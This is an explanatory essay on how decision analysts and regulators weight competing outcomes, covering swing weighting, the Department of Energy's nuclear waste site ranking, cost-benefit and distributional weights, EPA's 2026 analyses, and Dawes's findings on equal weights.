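Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, credit a popular remedy, swing weighting, to a 1986 book by von Winterfeldt and Edwards. For the clean-air rules, the analyst describes an imaginary option that is as bad on every attribute as the worst of the real ones. It avoids no deaths, costs $900 million and eliminates 2,000 jobs. The minister then chooses one attribute to move from its worst level to its best. If the minister picks deaths, that swing gets 100 points and the starting option gets 0. The minister scores the other two swings in between. If saving $900 million would be 90 percent as big an improvement as avoiding 100 deaths, it gets 90. If keeping the 2,000 jobs would be a fifth as big an improvement, it gets 20.

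| Imaginary option | Deaths avoided | Cost ($ million) | Jobs lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst on everything | 0 | 900 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Best on deaths only | 100 | 900 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Best on cost only | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 90 |
| Best on jobs only | 0 | 900 | 0 | 20 |

The analyst divides each score by 210, their total, and gets weights of 0.476 for deaths, 0.429 for cost and 0.095 for jobs. With each attribute scored from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, A totals 0.476, N 0.524 and B 0.605. These match the totals from the original weights after rescaling, because the minister's answers imply the same trade-off rates. 100 deaths are worth 100 points and $900 million is worth 90, so one death is worth $10 million. By the same reasoning, a job is worth $100,000.

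A careful analyst reads those rates back to the minister. Suppose the minister thinks $10 million is too low and wants to reduce the score for cost. If the other two scores stay at 100 and 20, B remains first until the cost score falls from 90 to about 55, where A overtakes it. So the analyst can ask whether saving $900 million is worth at least 55 percent as much as avoiding 100 deaths. A minister who is sure that it is can choose B without settling on an exact score.

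Groups can do this too. Parnell and Trainor have each member spread 100 points over the attributes, taking account of each attribute's range. Members with unusual answers explain them, and everybody votes again until the group agrees on the order of the weights. They then vote on the sizes of the weights and average the results. If members still disagree, the analysts record the disagreement and test whether it affects the choice, though in their experience it often doesn't.

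Matching to indifference finds weights without using points. The analyst describes two options that differ on two attributes, leaves one number blank, and asks the minister to fill it in so that the two options are equally good. For example, two rules eliminate the same number of jobs, but one avoids 40 deaths and costs $200 million, while the other avoids 100 deaths and has its cost left blank. If the minister fills in $800 million, then avoiding 60 more deaths is worth $600 million, or $10 million each. A second match, between jobs and money, gives the remaining weight.

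The analyst should then ask for a third match, between deaths and jobs, even though the first two already imply an answer of 100 jobs per death. If the minister says 300, at least one of the three answers has to change. The method can't determine which, but the minister now knows that the weights aren't settled.

The third technique uses lotteries and suits policies with uncertain results. The minister compares rule A, which is best on deaths and worst on everything else, with a gamble. With probability *p*, the gamble yields an ideal policy that avoids 100 deaths, costs nothing and eliminates no jobs. Otherwise it yields a disaster that avoids no deaths, costs $900 million and eliminates 2,000 jobs. The ideal has a utility of 1 and the disaster has 0, so the *p* that makes the minister indifferent equals the utility of A, which is also the weight on deaths. For a minister with the weights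 above, it would be 47.6 percent. The analyst repeats the question for an option that is best only on cost, and again for one that is best only on jobs.

The minister gives the three probabilities separately. If they don't add up to 100 percent, the analyst needs one of Keeney's formulas with product terms instead of a plain sum.

Troffaes and Sahlin propose a variant in which the prize is the most valued single swing, here the avoidance of 100 deaths with cost and jobs still at their worst. A score of 90 for cost then means that the minister would be indifferent between saving $900 million for certain and a 90 percent chance of avoiding 100 deaths. This defines the points in swing weighting exactly, in terms of choices. But the analyst then divides the probabilities by their sum, so the weights always add up to 1 and can't be used to detect that a sum is the wrong formula.

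In their usual form, swing weighting and lotteries also require people to judge extreme cases. No minister will ever have to consider a policy that costs $900 million, eliminates 2,000 jobs and saves nobody, so the answers may not be well thought out. In an example about removing an invasive species from a body of water, Troffaes and Sahlin instead start from the best level on every attribute and ask how bad it would be to drop one level on one of them. They also accept a range of probabilities from people who cannot give an exact one.

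### Five sites for nuclear waste

Larichev and Olson, in *High Level Waste Repository Selection*, describe the Department of Energy's study as probably the best-known multiple-criteria study. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Department responsible for finding a permanent underground store for spent reactor fuel. It had to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for "characterization", which involved digging exploratory shafts and testing the rock at depth. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, wrote that this might cost up to $1 billion per site. The five nominees were Yucca Mountain in Nevada (volcanic tuff), Hanford in Washington State (basalt), and Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah (all salt).

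Panels of specialists estimated what would happen at each site. Four senior managers from the Department of Energy supplied the value judgments in structured discussions with decision analysts. They considered 14 attributes for the period before the repository closed. Eight were kinds of death, classified by whether the victim was a worker or a member of the public, whether the cause was radiation, and whether the death happened at the repository or in transport. The other six were damage to scenery, damage to historic sites, damage to wildlife, disruption of local communities, the cost of building the repository, and the cost of transporting the waste.

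The managers judged a worker's death to be as bad as $1 million of extra cost and the death of a member of the public as bad as $4 million. They valued reducing community disruption from the worst level on its scale to none at $500 million, and doing the same for damage to scenery at $100 million. With these rates, the analysts could express all of a site's harms in millions of dollars and add them up to a total, T. A site's utility was 121 − T/200, so one point was worth $200 million. The constants put the best imaginable combination at 100 and the worst at 0.

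| Site | Expected deaths | Health and safety ($ million) | Environment and communities ($ million) | Costs ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 40 | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | 75.7 |
| Richton Dome | 39 | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | 70.1 |
| Deaf Smith | 43 | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | 66.9 |
| Davis Canyon | 44 | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | 61.3 |
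| Hanford | 72 | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | 48.5 |

Cost determines this ranking because the most expensive site costs $5,450 million more than the cheapest, while all the other harms together differ by at most $158 million. The Department attributed this to earlier rounds of screening, which had removed sites that were bad for health or the environment but had not considered cost.

If we convert the managers' trade-offs into swing weights over the ranges the analysts used, costs get 95 percent of the weight, the environment and communities a little over 3 percent, and health and safety less than 2 percent. The health and safety weight is so small because, at $1 million or $4 million per death, all the deaths on the scale are worth $350 million, while costs can vary by $19 billion. This will shock anyone who reads weights as importance, but anyone who objects to the 2 percent has to explain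 which of those numbers is wrong.

The Department of Energy tested values for a worker's death and a public death at 5 and 25 times the original figures, and the order of the sites did not change. On its figures, Richton Dome overtakes Yucca Mountain only at about 62 times the original values, or $62 million for a worker and nearly $250 million for a member of the public. The two sites differ by less than one expected death in total. Richton Dome does better on health because fewer of the expected deaths would be among the public. Most of those public deaths would result from ordinary transport accidents.

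### Weighing the next 100,000 years

The managers used matching to weight the two attributes for the period after closure, the radioactive releases in the first 10,000 years and those in the following 90,000. They compared two hypothetical sites. The first leaks almost nothing in the first period and 100 times the government's 10,000-year limit in the second. The other leaks ten times the limit in the first period and almost nothing in the second. One opinion put to the managers was that the first site is better because regulations emphasize the early period. Another was that the second is better because it leaks only a tenth as much in total. They eventually adopted a third, that the sites are equally good because they leak at about the same rate per year.

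That judgment was enough to determine the weights. The managers had agreed that utility should fall in proportion to releases, from 100 for no release to 0 at the limit (or nine times the limit in the longer second period). The two sites therefore score

99.99k₁ − 1,011.11k₂ and −900k₁ + 99.99k₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are the weights on the two periods. If the scores are equal and the weights add up to 1, then k₁ = 0.526 and k₂ = 0.474. The analysts also tried k₁ = 1, for people who care only about the first 10,000 years, and k₁ = 0.1, for people who think a given release is equally bad in either period.

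The specialists expected so little leakage at any site that these weights hardly mattered. On the 100-point scale, the sites' expected utilities after closure ranged from 99.76 for Hanford to 99.99 for Davis Canyon and Richton Dome.

The last weight set the trade-off between effects before and after closure, and the Department of Energy varied it over the whole range instead of fixing it. With the best estimates, the order of the sites stayed the same for any post-closure weight up to about 0.99, and Hanford was always last. The analysts also translated these weights into cancer deaths. At a post-closure weight of 0.21, a death before closure counts the same as a death after it. At 0.5, the government should accept 3.8 deaths before closure to avoid one afterwards, and at 0.99 it should accept more than 350.

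This stability depended on the specialists' forecasts. Under pessimistic assumptions about leakage after closure, Yucca Mountain lost first place at a post-closure weight of about 0.2 and fell out of the top three at about 0.35, a weight at which the government would accept about two early deaths to avoid one later. The stability also depended on counting costs. If all sites had cost the same, the top three would have been Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford at post-closure weights below 0.57, with Richton Dome replacing Hanford at higher weights.

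### Fifteen students instead of four managers

The ranking still depended on the values of four people from one office. In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle repeated the pre-closure part with 15 students at an environmental college in Washington State. They kept the Department's ratings of the sites but took new utility curves and weights from the students. Three students drew a curve for each attribute, and the researchers used the average.

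| Site | Utility before closure, managers | Utility before closure, students |
|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 75.7 | 68.0 |
| Richton Dome | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| Deaf Smith | 66.9 | 70.3 |
| Davis Canyon | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Hanford | 48.5 | 57.7 |

(Weiner and Quiggle print the managers' figure for Yucca Mountain as 75.2, but the Department's table and formula both give 75.7.)

Yucca Mountain fell from first place to third, and Richton Dome took the lead. Weiner and Quiggle attribute the change largely to the students' entirely different view of cost. Some students could not imagine a cost that would be too high.

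The Department of Energy had concluded that no reasonable change in the value judgments would alter its pre-closure ranking, but the students' answers did. The Department had mostly tested changes to one or two of the managers' trade-offs at a time, and none of those tests used values as far from the managers' as those of the students, who cared much less about money. One could call the students' values unreasonable, since on the managers' scales it takes a trade-off of about $62 million per worker to put Richton Dome first, but the method offers no way to decide which values are reasonable.

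The experiment is weak evidence about what the public would want. Each curve came from only three students, so one unusual answer could account for the 3.3 points between Richton Dome and Yucca Mountain, or the single point between Richton Dome and Deaf Smith. Weiner and Quiggle had also asked professors to rewrite the descriptive scales for scenery, historic sites, wildlife and communities. They then applied the Department's old ratings to curves the students had drawn for the new scales, so some of the change may come from the scales rather than the students' values. Some students may also have rated general importance and paid little attention to the ranges, as Parnell and Trainor's students did.

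Both groups ranked the same three sites highest. The Department had to choose three sites, so the new winner would not have changed a recommendation based only on the scores. Hanford ranked fifth for the managers and fourth for the students.

Weiner and Quiggle recommend that members of the public or representatives of the affected groups supply the curves and weights in such studies. Keeney and Raiffa's techniques would work as well with them as with managers, since an analyst can draw trade-offs out of anyone willing to answer. Choosing whom to ask about where nuclear waste should go is a political question.

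### How Hanford made the shortlist

On May 28, 1986, the Secretary of Energy announced that the President had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford for characterization (ExchangeMonitor, *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository*, 1986). The selection included the site with the lowest score but not the runner-up, Richton Dome.

The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) concedes that Hanford ranked fifth and attributes this to the site's high costs. Without costs, Hanford ranks first on the pre-closure attributes, and the official siting guidelines placed costs among the least important considerations. The Department added that its cost estimates were preliminary and that discounting spending decades ahead would shrink Hanford's disadvantage.

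The judgment "least important" has no amounts attached. The Department of Energy's *Overview of the Decision-Aiding Methodology* had explained that a weight should reflect the swing from the lowest score to the highest, and not "some ill-defined generic importance". By the Department's estimates, Hanford would cost $4,380 million more than Richton Dome and cause over 30 more deaths before closure. When costs are left out, Hanford leads only because it would do less damage to scenery and communities. For Hanford to reach the top three on the pre-closure attributes with costs included, every other weight would have to rise about 72-fold. This would mean valuing the prevention of a worker's death at $72 million, the prevention of a death among the public at almost $290 million, and sparing a community the worst level of disruption at $36 billion. The Secretary did not defend any such figures.

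The Department of Energy had a better argument, which was that it was choosing three sites to investigate and only one would become a repository. As it had pointed out in the foreword to the utility analysis, this is like choosing a portfolio of investments, and the three best individual sites need not make the best trio. If an unforeseen problem affected salt in general, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith would fail together, and a basalt site such as Hanford would be valuable as insurance. Scoring each site separately leaves this out, because the value of investigating Hanford depends on which other sites are on the list. Investigating Hanford would also cost about the same as investigating any other site, and the government would pay its high construction costs only if it built there.

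This explains why the list had one site each in tuff, basalt and salt, but not why the salt site was Deaf Smith rather than Richton Dome. Richton Dome ranked higher when all attributes were included, and Deaf Smith ranked higher when costs were left out. The Department of Energy preferred Deaf Smith partly because it finished in the top three in most of the combinations of attributes the analysts tried, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth. But such a count depends on which combinations the analysts happened to try, and it ignores how far apart the sites were in each.

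Two reviews in the same journal issue were critical. Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987), in *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, thought the utility analysis was well done, although they disagreed with some of the trade-offs and questioned the construction of two scales. They found the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing". Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize for Selecting a Nuclear Repository*, objected that the Department had appealed to the merits of a portfolio without analyzing any portfolios. His own analysis found that another set of three sites was better than the Department's by the equivalent of $100 million to $400 million. It also found that investigating sites one after another, instead of three at once, would save the equivalent of $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion, mainly because each investigation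 was expensive.

Keeney had worked on the utility analysis, so he was not a neutral critic, and the article called for a more thorough study that would include the chance of finding a disqualifying fault at each site. Still, the Department could have tested its best argument for Hanford with its own method but had not done so.

After Congress amended the Nuclear Waste Policy Act in 1987, the government studied only Yucca Mountain in detail. The site had ranked first for the managers and third for the students. According to Weiner and Quiggle, no methodical analysis informed that decision, which was apparently based on a single attribute, political feasibility.

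## The view that weights should be what people would pay

Cost-benefit analysis takes its weights from everyone a policy affects. The analyst estimates what these people would pay to get each good effect and to avoid each bad one, and uses those amounts as the weights.

One argument for weighting goods by what people would pay is that a policy mostly spends other people's money and changes other people's lives, so an official's own tastes should not decide what counts. Under this approach, a minister who doesn't care about scenery has to use the same price for it as a minister who hikes every weekend.

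Using the same prices in every department can also save lives. Suppose one agency enforces a rule that costs $100 million and avoids 2 deaths, while another turns down a program that would avoid deaths at $2 million each. Moving the $100 million to the rejected program would avoid 50 deaths instead of 2. Agencies that draw weights from their own managers can easily end up with gaps like this, because nothing requires another agency's managers to agree with the Department of Energy's managers on the value of avoiding a death.

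Outsiders can also check a price against evidence such as wages, house prices or surveys, whereas the only way to check a minister's swing weight is to question the minister again.

### The price of a small risk

Economists ask what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, because most people would give everything they had to avoid certain death, and that answer doesn't help in choosing between clean-air rules. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The *value of a statistical life* is the payment divided by the change in risk. In this group it is $100 ÷ 0.00001, or $10 million, the figure used for *v* in the clean-air case.

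Nobody in the group has put a price on a particular person's life, but this will not satisfy people who think lives have no price. The figure also holds only for small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not accept $5 million for a 50 percent chance of being killed.

Much of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year, workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. But real jobs always differ in other ways too, some workers do not know the risks, and people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than others do. Economists also use surveys, though the answers can change with the wording of the question.

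In recent years US agencies have used figures of roughly $10 million to $14 million. In the clean-air case, B ranks first at any value between $5.75 million and $14.5 million, so the agencies could disagree on the figure and still choose the same rule.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

A policy with a positive total can still make some people worse off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed justifying such policies by what is now called the compensation test. A policy passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. With *v* at 10, the people who breathe cleaner air under B gain $400 million and everyone else loses $230 million, so the people who gain could cover the whole loss and keep $170 million.

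The test does not require the winners to pay the losers anything. If they did pay, nobody would end up worse off and few people would object. If they don't, a worker who loses a job under B is still worse off, even though the winners could have compensated them.

Defenders of the test reply that governments make thousands of decisions, and people who lose from one will gain from others. If governments always choose the option with the largest total, nearly everyone should come out ahead. But this works only if the losses do not keep falling on the same people. Suppose a city must put an incinerator in one of two neighborhoods of equal size. Households in the rich neighborhood would each pay $500 to keep it away, while those in the poor one would each pay $150, mainly because they have less money. By the test, the city should build both this incinerator and the next one in the poor neighborhood.

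The test can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a policy may pass the test and that, once the policy is in force, its repeal may pass too. This can happen because the policy changes how well off people are, and so changes what they would pay.

### A dollar to the rich and a dollar to the poor

Suppose a policy imposes a $100 cost on someone with an income of $200,000 a year and gives $60 to someone with an income of $25,000. The total is −$40, so the policy fails the compensation test. Yet $60 probably matters more to the poorer person than $100 does to the richer one.

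*Distributional weights* are meant to correct for this. The analyst multiplies each person's gain or loss by

(y_ref / y)^e,

where y is the person's income, y_ref is a reference income such as the national median, and e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If e is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If e is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, so a raise of 1 percent is worth the same to everybody.

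One income is eight times the other, so a dollar to the poorer person counts for 8^e times as much as a dollar to the richer one. The policy passes if 60 × 8^e is more than 100, which requires e to be above about 0.25.

| e | Relative weight of the poorer person's dollar | The $60 gain, in the richer person's dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | fails |
| 0.25 | 1.68 | 101 | just passes |
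| 1 | 8 | 480 | passes |
| 1.3 | 14.9 | 896 | passes |
| 1.4 | 18.4 | 1,103 | passes |

Economists have estimated e from surveys of happiness, from how steeply governments tax the rich, and from what people pay to avoid financial risk. Most estimates are well above 0.25, so anyone who accepts weights of this kind should approve the policy.

Many economists still reject the weights, because a government that wants to help the poor can do so more cheaply through taxes and benefits. At an e of 1.4, the analyst should approve any policy that takes $100 from the richer person and delivers more than $5.44 to the poorer one, even if the rest is wasted. If the tax system could deliver $80 of every $100, the government would do better to reject the policy in the example and raise taxes instead. On this argument, regulators should maximize the unweighted total and leave redistribution to the legislature.

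That is good advice if the legislature then redistributes. If it won't, the poorer person gets either $60 or nothing, and the more efficient transfer is hypothetical, like the compensation in Kaldor and Hicks's test.

A second disagreement is about evidence. Cost-benefit analysis was appealing because its weights came from the public's own trade-offs, but no one can tell from purchases how much a dollar matters to one person compared with another. Whoever picks e therefore makes a value judgment on the public's behalf. Supporters of weights answer that setting e to 0 is also a value judgment, and one that few people would defend if they had to state it explicitly.

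US agencies already depart from willingness to pay by generally using a single value of a statistical life for everyone, although rich people would pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk. This favors the poor when somebody else bears the cost, but it can hurt them when they pay for the safety themselves. Suppose a rule adds $80 to the price of a car and cuts each buyer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. An agency that values the cut at $100 will approve the rule, but a buyer who would pay only $40 for it loses $40.

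The choice of reference income can also reverse a result when an analyst weights some items and not others. If everything is weighted, the reference income multiplies the whole total and cannot change its sign. Suppose instead that an agency values each death avoided at $10 million, unweighted, and weights the costs with an e of 1. A rule that avoids one death and costs people with incomes of $25,000 a year a total of $6 million passes if the reference income is $25,000. It fails if the reference income is $50,000, because the cost then counts as $12 million.

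US guidance is in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The 2003 version tells agencies to describe who gains and who loses separately from the total. A revision in November 2023 allowed agencies to present weighted totals as well and recommended an e of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. In Britain, recent editions of the Treasury's *Green Book*, the manual for appraising public spending, put e at 1.3 and ask officials who use weights to show the unweighted results too. A British official could therefore report that the $100-for-$60 policy fails without weights and passes with them, as could an American official under the 2023 revision.

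### When an agency stops pricing clean air

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health gains from reducing ozone and fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometers across). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) report in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that avoided deaths from these two pollutants have made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulations for several decades.

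EPA (2026) announced the change in an economic analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". To put a monetary value on a ton of pollution, an analyst has to estimate where the pollution goes, how many people breathe it, how many of them die as a result and what each avoided death is worth. Each step adds uncertainty. EPA often used a national average benefit per ton as a shortcut, which treats a ton released next to a city like one released in a desert. The agency also considers the health effects harder to measure now that the air is cleaner. It will keep counting the tons, and may price the health effects again when it trusts its models enough.

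The agency has said that declining to price health effects does not mean ignoring them. Its turbine analysis describes these effects in words, including asthma attacks and early deaths, but it gives numbers only for emissions and not for the deaths the limits would prevent.

Critics answer that leaving a good out of a sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Without a price on deaths avoided, the clean-air totals become −1,100 for A, −230 for B and 0 for doing nothing. Doing nothing then ranks first, and would still rank first if B saved 40,000 lives instead of 40.

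The turbine rule shows the effect on a small scale. It tightens the limits for some turbines, at a cost of $19.4 million for 2025 to 2032, discounted at 3 percent a year. It loosens them for certain large, efficient turbines, which saves their operators between $53 million and $106 million, mostly in fuel. EPA therefore reports a net saving of $34 million to $87 million. That total leaves out both the cleaner air from the tighter limits and the extra pollution from the looser ones. By that total alone, the best rule would have loosened the limits for the large turbines without tightening any others.

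EPA tightened some limits anyway, which supports its claim that health still counts. Either somebody judged that the cleaner air was worth at least $19.4 million, or the Clean Air Act required the limits regardless of their value. If somebody did make that judgment, nobody outside the agency can compare it with the dollar value that EPA or another department puts on health elsewhere.

Hubbell and Krupnick also dispute the charge of false precision. They write that for decades EPA published ranges alongside its central estimates, and that outside panels, including the National Academies, reviewed and supported its methods. They add that compliance costs are also uncertain, because nobody can predict how cheaply companies will learn to meet a limit. The turbine analysis has a few lines on that uncertainty, including an acknowledgment that the cost estimates may be too high, but it still reports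 costs in dollars. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he once led the EPA team that developed the software behind the old health estimates. But the unequal treatment of costs and benefits is easy to verify, and it shifts every total in the same direction.

EPA's criticism of how officials used the old numbers has merit. When it tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it promised in a press release up to 4,500 fewer early deaths and as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent in 2032. Those phrases give the top of the range but not the bottom. Publishing the whole range would fix this. Counting the deaths as zero would also be a point estimate, and one that few scientists who study fine particles would accept.

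An uncertain estimate can also be precise enough to decide on. At $10 million per death avoided, B in the clean-air case breaks even if it avoids 23 deaths. If the experts think B would avoid between 30 and 60, the government can adopt it without knowing the exact number. If they think the range is 5 to 60, the uncertainty could change the decision, and the minister should hear about it. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which EPA cites as its guidance, recommends calculating a threshold like this when important effects have no price.

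### The $1.3 trillion repeal

In February 2026 EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks, along with the basis for those limits, the 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. The agency's web page on the repeal, *Final Rule* (2026), puts the savings to Americans at over $1.3 trillion.

That figure covers the costs the repeal removes between 2027 and 2055: about $1.1 trillion for building more efficient vehicles and $200 billion for chargers and related equipment. It does not subtract the costs the repeal adds. FactCheck.org, in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, explains that drivers will spend more on fuel and also on maintenance, since electric vehicles are cheaper to maintain. In one of EPA's scenarios, these added costs total almost $1.5 trillion, and the repeal makes the country $180 billion worse off.

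EPA ran four scenarios, and the other three favor the repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) gives the full range as a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion. This spread of $1,100 billion comes from two assumptions about fuel. Different weights on harm to health or the climate cannot explain it, because all four scenarios leave out the money value of any such harm.

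The case for the repeal depends partly on the price of oil. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) bases two scenarios on the government's main energy forecasts, in which oil costs about $91 a barrel. The other two use $47, partly because the President's policies are meant to make fuel cheaper. Cheaper fuel makes efficient vehicles less valuable and the repeal more attractive. The forecasters also publish a case with high oil prices, but EPA did not use it, and the forecasts it used predate the war on Iran. Two people with identical values could disagree about the repeal because they expect different oil prices, and one of those expectations will eventually prove closer.

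The other assumption is about how car buyers value fuel savings. Some studies suggest that buyers will pay extra for an efficient car only up to the value of the fuel it saves in about two and a half years. Suppose an efficient model costs $2,000 more and saves $400 a year for 15 years, or $6,000 in all (ignoring discounting). A buyer who counts only the first two and a half years of savings, or $1,000, chooses the other car.

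This buyer may be making a mistake, in which case a rule that puts them in the efficient car leaves them $4,000 better off, and repealing it takes that gain away. Or the buyer may dislike something the engineers left out, such as weak acceleration or a short driving range, enough to give up $5,000 in later fuel savings. In that case the repeal makes the buyer better off. Two of EPA's scenarios count fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life, as if the first explanation were true. The other two count only two and a half years of fuel costs, as if the second were true of every buyer.

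The choice is awkward for anyone who wants weights to be what people would pay. EPA quotes the principle in the 2003 Circular A-4 that the "individual preferences of the affected population" should guide the analysis. Buyers who refuse to pay for later fuel savings seem to have shown their preference, but their refusal shows what the savings are worth to them only if they understood what they were refusing. Wages raise the same problem when workers don't know how dangerous a job is.

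EPA's review of the research finds no consensus on how buyers value fuel savings, and the agency describes its scenarios as bounds. Several economists who study the question think the lower bound on fuel costs is far too low. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale, Mark Jacobsen of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues told EPA that the literature does not support it. They also say the agency counts one cost twice, because its model already includes what manufacturers spend to maintain performance while improving efficiency, so it should not also assume that buyers lose performance. The assumption looks even weaker for heavy trucks. According to the Federal Register (2026), which printed the final rule, some commenters pointed out that companies buying trucks already take fuel and maintenance into account.

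Resources for the Future (2026), the Washington research institute where Hubbell and Krupnick work, estimated this loss directly, for cars and light trucks only, and found that the standards would have cost buyers $114 billion in features they wanted. Counting only two and a half years of fuel implies a loss of $665 billion.

### What a ton of carbon does to the total

Resources for the Future also added up the effects of repealing the car standards up to 2050. Car buyers gain $717 billion before fuel costs, mainly from lower prices, but paying for the extra fuel leaves them $170 billion worse off. Manufacturers gain $864 billion because they no longer have to make cars more efficient and sell more electric ones than buyers want. The added greenhouse gases do $1.4 trillion of damage, so the country loses $710 billion overall.

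This result does depend on a weight. Without a price on climate damage, the same model shows a net gain of $694 billion.

A rough calculation does the same for EPA's scenarios. In 2024, when EPA adopted the limits for cars and lighter trucks, it valued the climate benefit of avoiding 7.2 billion tons of emissions at $1.6 trillion, or about $220 a ton. The agency now expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion tons. At the 2024 value per ton, those emissions would do about $1.8 trillion of damage.

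| Estimate of the repeal's net benefit ($ billion) | Climate unpriced | Climate priced |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's least favorable scenario: main oil forecast, lifetime fuel costs | −180 | about −2,000 |
| EPA's most favorable scenario: cheap oil, 2.5 years of fuel costs | +920 | about −900 |
| Outside model, cars and light trucks only | +694 | −710 |

If climate damage has no price, the factual assumptions determine whether the repeal comes out ahead in EPA's scenarios. At the 2024 price, the repeal loses under every set of assumptions in the table. The switching weight for EPA's most favorable scenario is about $110 a ton, half the 2024 figure, and the outside model also breaks even at about half the price it used. Someone who valued the damage at a quarter of the 2024 price or the outside model's price could still support the repeal on the outside model's figures, but not under EPA's least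 favorable scenario, where the repeal loses money even with climate damage left out.

The price of a ton of emissions combines forecasts of how much harm it will do with value judgments about whose harm to count. During Trump's first term, for example, EPA's main estimates for a rule on power plants left out climate benefits to people in other countries. This time EPA argued that the warming caused by the repeal would be too small compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. Resources for the Future replies that many small changes add up, so analysts should count each one and state the uncertainty.

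The discount rate is also a weight on later years relative to earlier ones. The figures above use 3 percent a year, which makes $100 in 2055 worth about $42 in 2026. Federal Register also reports results at 7 percent, which makes the same $100 worth about $14. At 7 percent, even the gross savings never exceed $870 billion, so the claim of $1.3 trillion depends on using the 3 percent rate.

Health has less influence on the sign of the net benefit. "EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society", by two lawyers at New York University in *The Regulatory Review*, projects that the extra soot and smog will cause over 2,500 early deaths a year. Valued at $10 million each, 2,500 deaths come to $25 billion a year. EPA's final rule calls the effects on such pollutants marginal, so the two sides disagree about the number of deaths as well as whether to price them. Over 29 years, the lawyers'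 figure comes to about $725 billion before discounting, which is not enough on its own to outweigh a gain of $920 billion.

EPA says it did not rely on any of these totals. It repealed the limits because it concluded that the law gave it no power to set them, and it produced the analysis because an executive order requires one. But its officials used the $1.3 trillion to defend the repeal in public.

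In the outside model, leaving the climate aside, manufacturers gain $864 billion and car buyers lose $170 billion. The repeal passes the compensation test because manufacturers could compensate the buyers five times over, but nobody expects them to. With an e of 1.4, the weighted gains and losses would cancel out if the people who receive the profits had a little over three times the income of the car buyers. It is hard to trace who receives the profits, because pension funds and foreign investors own much of the industry. EPA's analysis does not weigh manufacturers' gains against buyers' losses, because the agency assumes that manufacturers pass all their costs on to buyers and so have nothing to gain from the repeal.

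## The view that exact weights seldom matter

Eliciting people's trade-offs is slow. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, reports that Keeney once needed eight hours to obtain one person's utility function for eleven attributes of energy policy. In the 1970s several American psychologists argued that much of this effort is wasted, because equal weights will usually do almost as well if the analyst picks the right attributes and knows whether more of each is good or bad.

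### Equal weights against fitted weights

Their evidence came from prediction. A university that wants to know which applicants will do well can use regression to calculate the weights on test scores and grades that best fit how past students did. With equal weighting, the university instead puts every measure on a common scale, with the same average and spread, reverses any measure on which lower is better, and adds the results.

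In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes compared both methods with human judges and with random weights. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The figures for the fitted weights come from cases that the regression had not used.

| Prediction | Sample | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
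|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 personality scores | 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, from 10 measures | 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty, from 3 measures | 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The two groups of judges who predicted the grades were 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon. In the last row, the judges were an admissions committee, and their figure was calculated from only 23 of the 111 students. In another comparison, experimenters assigned values to ellipses using a formula that multiplied the ellipses' features in pairs. Adding the features with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97 with these values, as high as the best possible weights gave.

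Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights on grades and faculty ratings, but they clearly lost to the fitted weights on the psychiatric patients. Fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample along with real patterns. Dawes estimates that they may need 15 or 20 cases per measure to do better than equal weights on new cases. The grades study had nine students per measure, and the psychiatric study had 78 patients.

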